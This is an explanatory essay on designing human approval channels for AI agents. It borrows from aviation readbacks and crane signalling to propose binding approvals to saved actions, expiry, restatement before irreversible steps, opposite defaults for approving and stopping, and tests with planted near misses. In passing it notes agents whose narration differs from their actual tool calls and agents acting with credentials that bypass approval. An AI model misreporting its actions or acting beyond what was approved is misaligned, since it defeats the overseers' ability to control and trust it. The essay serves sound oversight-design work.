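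This position paper argues from existing research and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence is close to the subject, including the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, though Passi helped write both papers, so they aren't independent. Other evidence is more remote, such as an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The paper shows that approval fatigue is plausible and that users complain of it, but it doesn't measure how many wrong requests a tired person approves.

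One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while they keep track of a plan that is still unfolding. Evidence from aviation partly supports their reply. Controllers have had decades to adapt to readbacks, yet on the Volpe tapes they left about a third of the errors uncorrected. They corrected the rest, so a repetitive check can still be useful after long practice.

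Tired people may approve requests without reading them, so a correct identifier is weak evidence that the person paid attention. When Ruth clicks a button, the software supplies the identifier, so the record shows only which button she clicked. She could have clicked it without reading a word. Typing a five-letter label takes more attention, because she has to find the label and copy it, but she can still copy it from the last line of a message and ignore the rest.

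She may also read everything on her screen and still not see what she is approving. Claude Code cuts off the preview it sends to a chat app after 200 characters, so the preview of a command that listed a dozen snapshots with names as long as orders-stage-0412 would omit the last names. Cloudflare's example for expense approvals sets the amount in its list of pending requests to zero, as a placeholder for the developer to replace. If the developer didn't replace it, every card would have the heading "$0" above a description with the real figure, and the identifier behind the button would still be correct.

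The time someone spends on a request is a rough indication of whether they read it carefully. Mitchell and colleagues propose recording whether people spend less time on each request while their approval rate stays the same, or fail to slow down when requests get more complicated. An approval that arrives one second after a long command appears is unlikely to reflect careful reading. But a long delay doesn't show that someone read carefully, since Ruth may leave a request open for ten minutes while she makes coffee.

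### Limiting reviewers' load

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, task rotation, and shifts that divide high-stakes oversight among several people. They also recommend that agents ask people only about decisions that need human judgement and leave mechanical checks to software. They neither propose nor test a maximum number of requests per hour. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, likewise lists the risk that oversight of many agents could become saturated faster than people can intervene.

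The same queue model that gave the odds of another pending request shows why load matters for cross-talk as well as for attention. Suppose Ruth alone answers 80 agents, each of which asks once an hour, and that both the arrivals and the time she takes vary at random. If ρ is the share of her time that the requests fill, the average number pending is

ρ / (1 − ρ),

and ρ is also the chance that another request is pending when she answers one.

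| Average time per request | Share of Ruth's time | Average number pending | Chance that another is pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 44% | 0.8 | 44% |
| 30 seconds | 67% | 2 | 67% |
| 40 seconds | 89% | 8 | 89% |

If she takes 45 seconds per request, reviewing fills the whole hour and the queue grows without limit. Telling her to read more carefully could therefore backfire, because going from 30 to 40 seconds per request would quadruple the number waiting and give each bare "yes" more requests it could be wrongly matched to. If Daniel took half the agents on a separate list, both could spend 40 seconds on each request, and each list would average only 0.8 pending requests.

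Batch review, another of the paper's suggestions, lets an agent finish a unit of work before a person checks its changes together. This reduces interruptions and lets the reviewer see how related changes fit together. But it suits only changes that people can still undo, and each approval covers more changes. If the software matches decisions to actions by position, a batch can also cause the mix-up between staging and production described above.

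### Planting known errors

The most direct proposal for measuring a reviewer's attention is to add a known error to an agent's output and check whether the reviewer catches it. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries. If the reviewer misses one, the organisation can order a break, a change of task or more training. In the snapshot channel, the planted error might be a request labelled as staging that names a production snapshot. The software would have to make sure that nothing happened if Ruth approved it.

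A small number of planted errors can detect only a large problem. If Ruth catches all 20 that she receives in a month, her true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If she misses two, the estimate is 10%, but the plausible range is about 1% to 32%. These figures also apply only to the kind of error that the organisation planted. Someone who reliably notices a production name under a staging label may still click the wrong one of two genuine requests, because neither contains a mistake.

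Planted errors might also change what people expect to find. Suppose Ruth handles 100 requests a day, one of which contains a planted error, and genuine mismatches are as rare as wrongly accepted clearances on the radio tapes, at one in 2,600. She would see about 26 planted errors for every real one. She might stay alert because errors keep appearing, or she might assume that any error she finds is a test and reject the request without telling anyone that something is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues did not try the method on people who approve agents' requests, so there is no evidence yet on which is more likely.

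Proponents of recording reviewers' attention acknowledge that it has costs. The records are a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use them to judge performance instead of to schedule breaks. Once a measure affects evaluations, reviewers may also work to improve their numbers rather than their oversight. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can wait before clicking.

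## Design rules for a shared oversight channel

### Where the comparison with aviation holds

An approval channel has some advantages over a radio frequency. Text stays on the screen, so Ruth can reread a request instead of remembering it. Approval software can also refuse any answer that lacks an identifier, whereas a controller can't stop a pilot from answering "roger". And an agent can usually wait for a query to be resolved, because deleting a snapshot five minutes late rarely harms anyone, while an aircraft keeps flying as its crew queries a clearance.

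Other differences make the agents' channel harder to manage. Pilots in Monan's reports described controllers as extremely busy when directing 18, 20 or 22 aircraft. WorkOS runs 80 agents, and a company can start many more within minutes. Agents also act faster than aircraft, and several copies of one language model may misread a message the same way at the same time.

The most important safeguard that air traffic control has and an approval channel lacks is radar. A controller who misses a wrong readback can still see on radar that the aircraft has left its intended path. Unless somebody builds an equivalent for the approval channel, the approver sees only what the agents write about themselves. An agent's account is also weaker evidence than a pilot's readback, because a language model can write "deleting the staging snapshot" and then produce a tool call that names a different snapshot.

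The causes of error therefore carry over better than the error rates measured on the radio tapes. Expectation and similar names can mislead anyone who reads requests, on a radar console or in Slack.

### Tie each approval to one version of one action

An approval should specify one request and the exact version of the action it permits, and it should work only once. If Ruth approves a deletion by Agent A, Agent B can't act on that approval, and Agent A can't use it for a second deletion.

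*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Its program, EffectMatch, holds an agent's changes until it has compared them with what someone approved. In 45 runs, the agent produced the right result, but the approval belonged to a different run. EffectMatch rejected all 45, but accepted them all when the researchers removed the check that ties an approval to its run. In another test, removing the rule that an approval can be used only once let a repeated approval take effect again in all 20 runs. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but the researchers constructed the faults, and the 45 runs were 15 tasks repeated three times. The tests don't show how often approvals are misapplied in ordinary work.

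The check also has to control the action, not just record it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved, and that an agent that holds its own password can act without any entry. In the paper's design, the approval record contains a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the content and that changes when the content does. Only a small checking program holds the password for the irreversible step, and it does nothing without a matching record. The paper reconstructs such records from 271,035 past examples of code review, translation and writing assistance, which shows the design is feasible, but it doesn't compare the design with a working approval system.

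The main difficulty is keeping passwords away from agents, because coding agents often run with the user's own credentials. Exact binding also doesn't help when Ruth has clicked the wrong request, so irreversible actions need a restatement as well.

### Let approvals expire, and void them when something changes

The simplest way to keep an action from changing between request and approval is to store it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes software that saves the complete tool call when the agent asks for approval and runs the saved copy once the call is approved. The agent can work on other things in the meantime without altering what Ruth is considering. If Ruth edits the request, the software should save her version as a new request and tie her approval to that one.

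A saved call can still have a different effect from the one the approver expected. Suppose she approves a clean-up script that reads its list of snapshots from another file. If a colleague then adds a production snapshot to that list, the same script will have a different effect. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) found that in 296 of 542 commits (55%), the approved object stayed the same while files it relied on changed. Asking an agent to name those files was unreliable, since the answers for a single task included five different sets. Using software to track the files is a safer way to decide when an approval is void.

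Changes outside the files can also make an approval outdated. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a company blocklists a vendor after someone has approved a payment to it. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at each privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a handoff to another agent. For the same reason, both unanswered requests and unused approvals should expire. Otherwise Ruth could approve a deletion on Monday and a delayed agent could carry it out on Thursday, after someone has started to rely on the snapshot.

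Strict voiding produces more requests. If a quarter of approvals became void before use, and each repeat ran the same risk, agents would have to ask

1 / (1 − 0.25) = 1.33

times per action on average. The extra requests would add to approval fatigue and to the number pending. A team can reduce them by ignoring changes that couldn't affect the decision, and by showing Ruth only what is different the second time. For an irreversible deletion, asking again is still cheaper than running a script she hasn't seen.

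### Distinct names, labelled answers and single decisions

Agents and requests need names that people won't mix up. Monan advised airlines not to give consecutive numbers to outbound and return flights that meet at the same airport. Monan also praised Pan American for calling itself "Clipper" on the radio, because "Pan American" might sound like "American". The two snapshot names differ only in the middle, where a hurried reader is likely to miss the difference. A screen could instead begin one request with "STAGING" and the other with "PRODUCTION, live customer data".

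Similar names appear in about half of the reports in which a crew took the wrong clearance, so they are worth avoiding. It is less certain how much renaming helps, because EUROCONTROL's figures conflict. Changing a naming scheme can break programs that rely on it, but only the name on the screen has to change, as long as the full name appears beside it so that people can find it in the logs.

Software can also draw attention to a request that departs from the pattern. If a controller told a crew to expect runway 23 left and then clears it for 23 right, Cardosi and colleagues recommend saying the new runway twice. If Ruth has just approved five staging deletions and the sixth request concerns production, the software should make that obvious.

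When several requests are pending, the software should refuse a bare "yes" and show Ruth the possible matches rather than let a language model guess which one she meant. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, two models correctly judged whether clearly addressed remarks were meant for them 98.6% and 99.5% of the time, but a third replied to 61.9% of the remarks clearly addressed to someone else. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes voice assistants that mistook a nearby speaker for their user and changed a request in progress because of what that person said. This evidence comes from conversations rather than approvals, so it supports the rule only indirectly, but it is enough to rule out guessing when Ruth could settle the matter with a click.

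Ruth will find the refusal irritating, especially if she thinks her meaning was obvious. She should therefore be able to fix it with one click on the right request, with none preselected. The software also has to treat requests that closed moments earlier as possible targets of a reply. If Daniel has just answered Agent A, only Agent B's request remains open, but Ruth's "yes" may be a late reply to Agent A. For destructive actions, it is simpler to require a label every time.

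Senders should ask for one decision per message. Cardosi and colleagues quote a report in which a pilot read back two altitudes wrongly in one reply. The controllers corrected the altitude for the turn but missed the error in the altitude for the climb. Ruth could likewise correct one mistake in a bundled request and overlook another. The tapes give only mixed support for a strict limit on length, and splitting seven deletions into seven requests would leave more requests pending. Instead, senders should split a request when a sensible reviewer might want to approve only part of it. Seven expired staging snapshots can share a request if it lists them all and Ruth must accept or reject the whole list, but a production snapshot should have its own request.

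### Restate the action before an irreversible step

Before an irreversible action is carried out, the channel should display the action, its target and the agent that requested it, in case the approver has clicked the wrong request.

The restatement has to be complete. In another report that Cardosi and colleagues quote, a controller told two aircraft in turn to fly heading 270. The second pilot replied that he was leaving 310 for 270. The controller took both numbers for headings, but the pilot was descending from 31,000 to 27,000 feet, and the aircraft lost its required distance from other traffic. "Proceeding with 0412" would be just as ambiguous in the snapshot channel. The restatement's wording should also come from the saved tool call. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* cites Weng's observation that a coding agent narrates its own approval dialog, and Weng's proposal that separate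 software should display the real action.

Aviation provides strong evidence that such a check catches errors but also misses many, since controllers corrected only about two-thirds of readback errors. A second prompt also takes time, and Ruth may click through it out of habit. Having her type "staging" or "production" instead could help, because the software can compare her word with the target. She might still copy the word from the screen without thinking, so a team should test this on its own reviewers before relying on it. Limiting the extra step to irreversible actions keeps it rare enough to stand out.

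### Name the person who decides, and treat silence as no approval

Every request should have one named person who makes the decision, and the software should take that person's identity from their login. It should not rely on a language model to keep track of identity, because the model's interface may merge everyone into one user, as happened in the tests for *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026).

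Construction sites use a similar rule. OSHA's *Signals—general requirements* (2012), part of the US workplace safety agency's rules for cranes, normally allows only one person at a time to signal to a crane. This prevents two people from giving an operator conflicting directions. In a chat channel, it would also prevent Ruth and Daniel from each assuming that the other has replied. The drawback is that the request stalls if Ruth is away, so Daniel should then be able to take it over with a message that shows he has done so. He still provides a second check, since he can see the request and stop it at any time. Some actions may deserve two approvals, but those need a rule for disagreements, and the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues leaves them out.

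If nobody answers, the agent shouldn't proceed, because silence may only mean that the approver is away. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the user on the approval screen that the agent won't proceed without an answer. The crane rules go further by requiring an operator who loses contact with the signaller to stop until they restore contact and the operator has understood a proper signal.

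Waiting can also do harm. If a disk will be full in an hour, an agent that waits for Ruth may let the customers' database crash. Agreeing beforehand on a fallback, such as moving old logs to another disk, lets the agent act on permission that somebody has already given. In less urgent cases, the agent can keep looking for an answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that do this and withdraw the question if they find one. The identifier of a withdrawn question must never become valid again, because Ruth may already be typing her reply.

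### Check the effect independently

After an agent acts, something other than the agent should compare the result with what was approved. This check is the nearest substitute for radar. An agent's report that it deleted the right snapshot comes from the party being checked, and even an accurate report of success can leave out something extra that a tool did. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, marking an invoice as paid triggers an automatic rule that also creates an unapproved notification.

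EffectMatch rejected all 144 test runs that had faults, such as a missing change or an altered value, and accepted every faultless run in that part of the study. When the researchers switched off the comparison, it accepted all the faulty runs too. The faults were artificial, and people had specified the correct results in advance, which is easier for a deletion than for open-ended work.

The check can prevent harm only where the software can hold a change before making it permanent, as many databases can. Once a payment has left the company, the check can only flag the error and stop later steps. It can also be too cautious. EffectMatch held up all the work that depended on 90 runs that had saved the correct result but broke off before recording success. The check also can't catch a mistaken approval, because if Ruth approved the wrong deletion, the result will match what she approved. Moving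 snapshots to a recycling area for a week would give people time to notice that error too.

### Opposite defaults for approving and stopping

An unclear approval should authorise nobody, while an unclear order to stop should halt every agent it might concern. The reason is the difference in cost between the two possible mistakes. If a wrong deletion is 100 times as bad as a needless pause, an agent needs odds of more than 100 to 1 to act on an approval. The costs are reversed for an order to stop a harmful deletion. If p is the chance that the order was meant for a particular agent, that agent should obey when

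p × 100 > (1 − p) × 1,

or whenever p exceeds about 1%. The same half-legible name can therefore be far too little evidence to start and more than enough to stop.

Crane rules have the same asymmetry. OSHA lets only one person direct a crane, but anyone who notices a safety problem must give the stop signal, and the operator must obey it no matter who gives it. The Government of Canada's *Canada Occupational Health and Safety Regulations* (2006) likewise reserved ordinary signals for a signaller but required operators to obey an emergency stop from anyone with permission to be on the site. These rules show that an industry can work with opposite defaults for ordinary signals and stop signals, though they are laws, not experiments.

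The misaddressed order at Amsterdam shows why a stop order should work even when it names the wrong agent. Monan describes another case, in which a trainee controller used the wrong call sign when telling a Navy jet to turn away from another aircraft, and the pilot ignored the instruction. If Ruth types "Agent A, stop" while Agent B is deleting production, both agents should stop.

Stopping can also do harm, however. Monan describes a hurried warning of an engine fire that reached the wrong aircraft, whose crew was setting full power for take-off and immediately aborted. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable. "Stop" should therefore mean that the agent starts no new step and brings the current one to a safe point that its developers have defined. For a deletion, that point is usually before the next snapshot.

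A broad stop also allows one nervous person to interrupt everyone. Applying it only to agents with approved or running actions in that channel limits the disruption, and a dedicated button prevents a remark such as "stop, that's hilarious" from counting. The stop also has to reach any agents they have started, as Reid and colleagues recommend, and the software should enforce it by blocking tool calls, because a model in the middle of a task may not read the message in time. A stop from anyone should cancel all outstanding approvals, so that work resumes only when the person responsible makes a fresh decision about each action.

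### Alternatives to a shared channel

Giving each agent its own channel prevents Agent B from seeing a yes meant for Agent A. But Ruth can still choose the wrong recipient, as can happen with text messages to a single aircraft, and nobody else is on the channel to notice. With 80 agents, she would also have 80 channels to watch. OSHA's crane rule, *Signals--radio, telephone or other electronic transmission of signals*, offers a useful compromise. It requires a dedicated channel but lets several cranes share one to coordinate their work, as long as each signal identifies its crane. Agents that never touch the same systems can have separate channels, but if Agent C may be copying a snapshot that Agent A wants to delete, the people in charge need to see both requests together.

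A single dispatcher collects requests from all the agents and decides which to show next. If Ruth sees one request at a time, there are fewer requests her answer could apply to. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system that sends every agent's permission requests and questions through one dispatcher. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* examines how to choose which waiting question a person should answer first. It cites an internal Anthropic study in which employees built their own tools to sort competing requests from agents.

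The dispatcher becomes a single point of failure, though, and a fault in it could misdirect every answer. It should therefore be ordinary code that passes on the saved action unaltered. It should also pause briefly between requests so that a click meant for one can't land on the next.

Asking people for fewer approvals would help with both cross-talk and fatigue. If 80 agents each ask once an hour, there is a 36% chance that a new request arrives during the 20 seconds a person takes to answer another. Letting software handle half of the requests would cut that chance to 20%. Reid and colleagues suggest that automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people decide on irreversible or unusual ones.

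A bad rule, however, approves every case it covers without anyone checking them. When Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed past translation decisions with automatic rules in place, they traced the added disagreement with the original reviewers to a single rule. They recommend that each rule state exactly which cases it covers. Reviewers may also lose practice if they see only the hardest cases, so Reid and colleagues advise leaving some decisions to people.

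Most teams do best to start by removing unnecessary requests, because this makes every other measure easier to sustain. A simple dispatcher can then order the remaining requests in a channel everyone can read. Separate channels suit agents whose work is independent.

### The snapshot example with the rules in place

Under these rules, the two requests from the original example would contain the following fields. The fingerprints are shortened.

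| Field | Agent A's request | Agent B's request |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and version | R-17, version 1 | K-82, version 1 |
| Action | Delete one snapshot | Delete one snapshot |
| Target | STAGING: orders-stage-0412 | PRODUCTION, live customer data: orders-prod-0412 |
| Fingerprint of the saved call | e41b | 90c7 |
| Person who decides | Ruth | Ruth |
| Expires | 14:32:10 | 14:32:31 |
| If nobody answers | Keep the snapshot | Keep the snapshot |

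An approval would repeat the identifier, version and fingerprint, and the software would add Ruth's name from her login and the time. Events would then unfold like this:

| Time | Event | State of R-17 | State of K-82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Agent A sends its request | Pending | Not yet sent |
| 14:02:31 | Agent B sends its request | Pending | Pending |
| 14:02:32 | Ruth's "yes, go ahead" arrives; the software refuses it and shows her both requests | Pending | Pending |
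| 14:02:45 | Ruth selects R-17 | Approved, awaiting confirmation | Pending |
| 14:02:46 | The software restates that Agent A will delete the staging snapshot, and asks her to type the environment | Approved, awaiting confirmation | Pending |
| 14:02:55 | Ruth types "staging" | Running | Pending |
| 14:03:00 | A separate program confirms that only orders-stage-0412 has gone | Closed | Pending |
| 14:32:31 | Nobody has answered Agent B | Closed | Expired |

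The rules add about 25 seconds to Ruth's work, and the production snapshot survives. If she had selected K-82 by mistake and then typed "staging", the word wouldn't have matched the target, and the software would have voided the approval. If Agent A had expanded its request to seven snapshots while she was reading, the new request would have been version 2 with a new fingerprint, and her approval of version 1 would not have matched any request. Daniel could have frozen both requests by pressing stop at any point before the deletion began.

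The wrong deletion could still happen in one way. Ruth could select K-82 and type the word "PRODUCTION" from the screen without taking in what it means, and every check would pass.

### An illustration of the remaining risk

Suppose that a channel handles 200 approvals a day, that 1% of them go to the wrong request, and that people catch 66% of those errors, the average rate at which controllers corrected readback errors on the Volpe tapes. The number that nobody catches is

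200 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.66) = 0.68,

or about 0.7 a day. That is roughly 250 a year. The traffic and the 1% are invented, and a team should replace all three numbers with its own.

By the same calculation, preventing mismatches would reduce missed errors more than adding a second reviewer. A second reviewer who independently caught 66% of the remaining errors would still leave one every four days, and would probably catch fewer than that, because a name that misleads Ruth may mislead Daniel too. If using labels and refusing bare answers reduced mismatches from 1% to 0.1%, a single reviewer would miss one error every 15 days.

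### Testing the channel with planted near misses

A planted near miss is a staged situation in which an approval could easily go to the wrong request. The software must block the resulting action, so that a failed test harms nothing. Teams should test the software first, without involving reviewers, using cases such as these:

- Two requests with similar names arrive a second apart, followed by a bare "yes".
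- An approval arrives after the agent has edited, withdrawn or repeated its request.
- A file that the approved script reads changes before the script runs.
- Someone who doesn't hold the decision sends an answer with a valid identifier.
- The agent's program restarts between the approval and the action.
- A person orders the wrong agent to stop.

The software should handle every case correctly every time. Randomly varying the timing helps expose faults that occur only when two messages cross. If 3,000 such runs produce no wrong action, the failure rate under those conditions is probably below one in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. The team should then switch off one rule at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did, and check that the matching test now fails. If it still passes, it wasn't testing that rule. For the stop order, the team should record the time until every affected agent, and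 any agent it started, has stopped acting.

Testing people takes longer. A team can plant errors, which *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls habituation testing. It can also replay real near misses, as Reid and colleagues suggest, first establishing the right answer with ample time and then counting how many errors reviewers catch under their normal load. If Ruth's team catches 18 of 20 planted mismatches on a quiet afternoon and 12 of 20 on a busy morning, the workload needs attention before the screen design.

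The same method can compare screens. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, who each made 12 approval decisions. One screen was a conventional prompt, and another added the exact details of the action. The last two contained identical facts, including the relevant policy and earlier actions, but one listed the history by time and the other organised it around the combined consequences. Any difference in results between those two would come from the layout alone. The experiment included legitimate requests as well as unsafe ones, because otherwise a screen that frightened people into rejecting everything would get a perfect score.

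A small trial can't settle such a comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 66% of errors caught to 85%, a team needs about 80 planted errors for each screen, and more if the same few people see them all. The team should also record how long reviewers take and how often they reject good requests. Afterwards, a reviewer who wasn't involved should try to work out from the log which request each answer was for. If that person can't, the team won't be able to investigate a real mismatch either.

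Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. They should report every suspected mismatch in the same way and learn immediately afterwards whether it was planted, so that nobody dismisses a real one as a drill. The team should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the naming scheme or the number of agents. If a planted near miss reaches the final block, agents on that channel shouldn't have permission to delete anything until the team finds out why.
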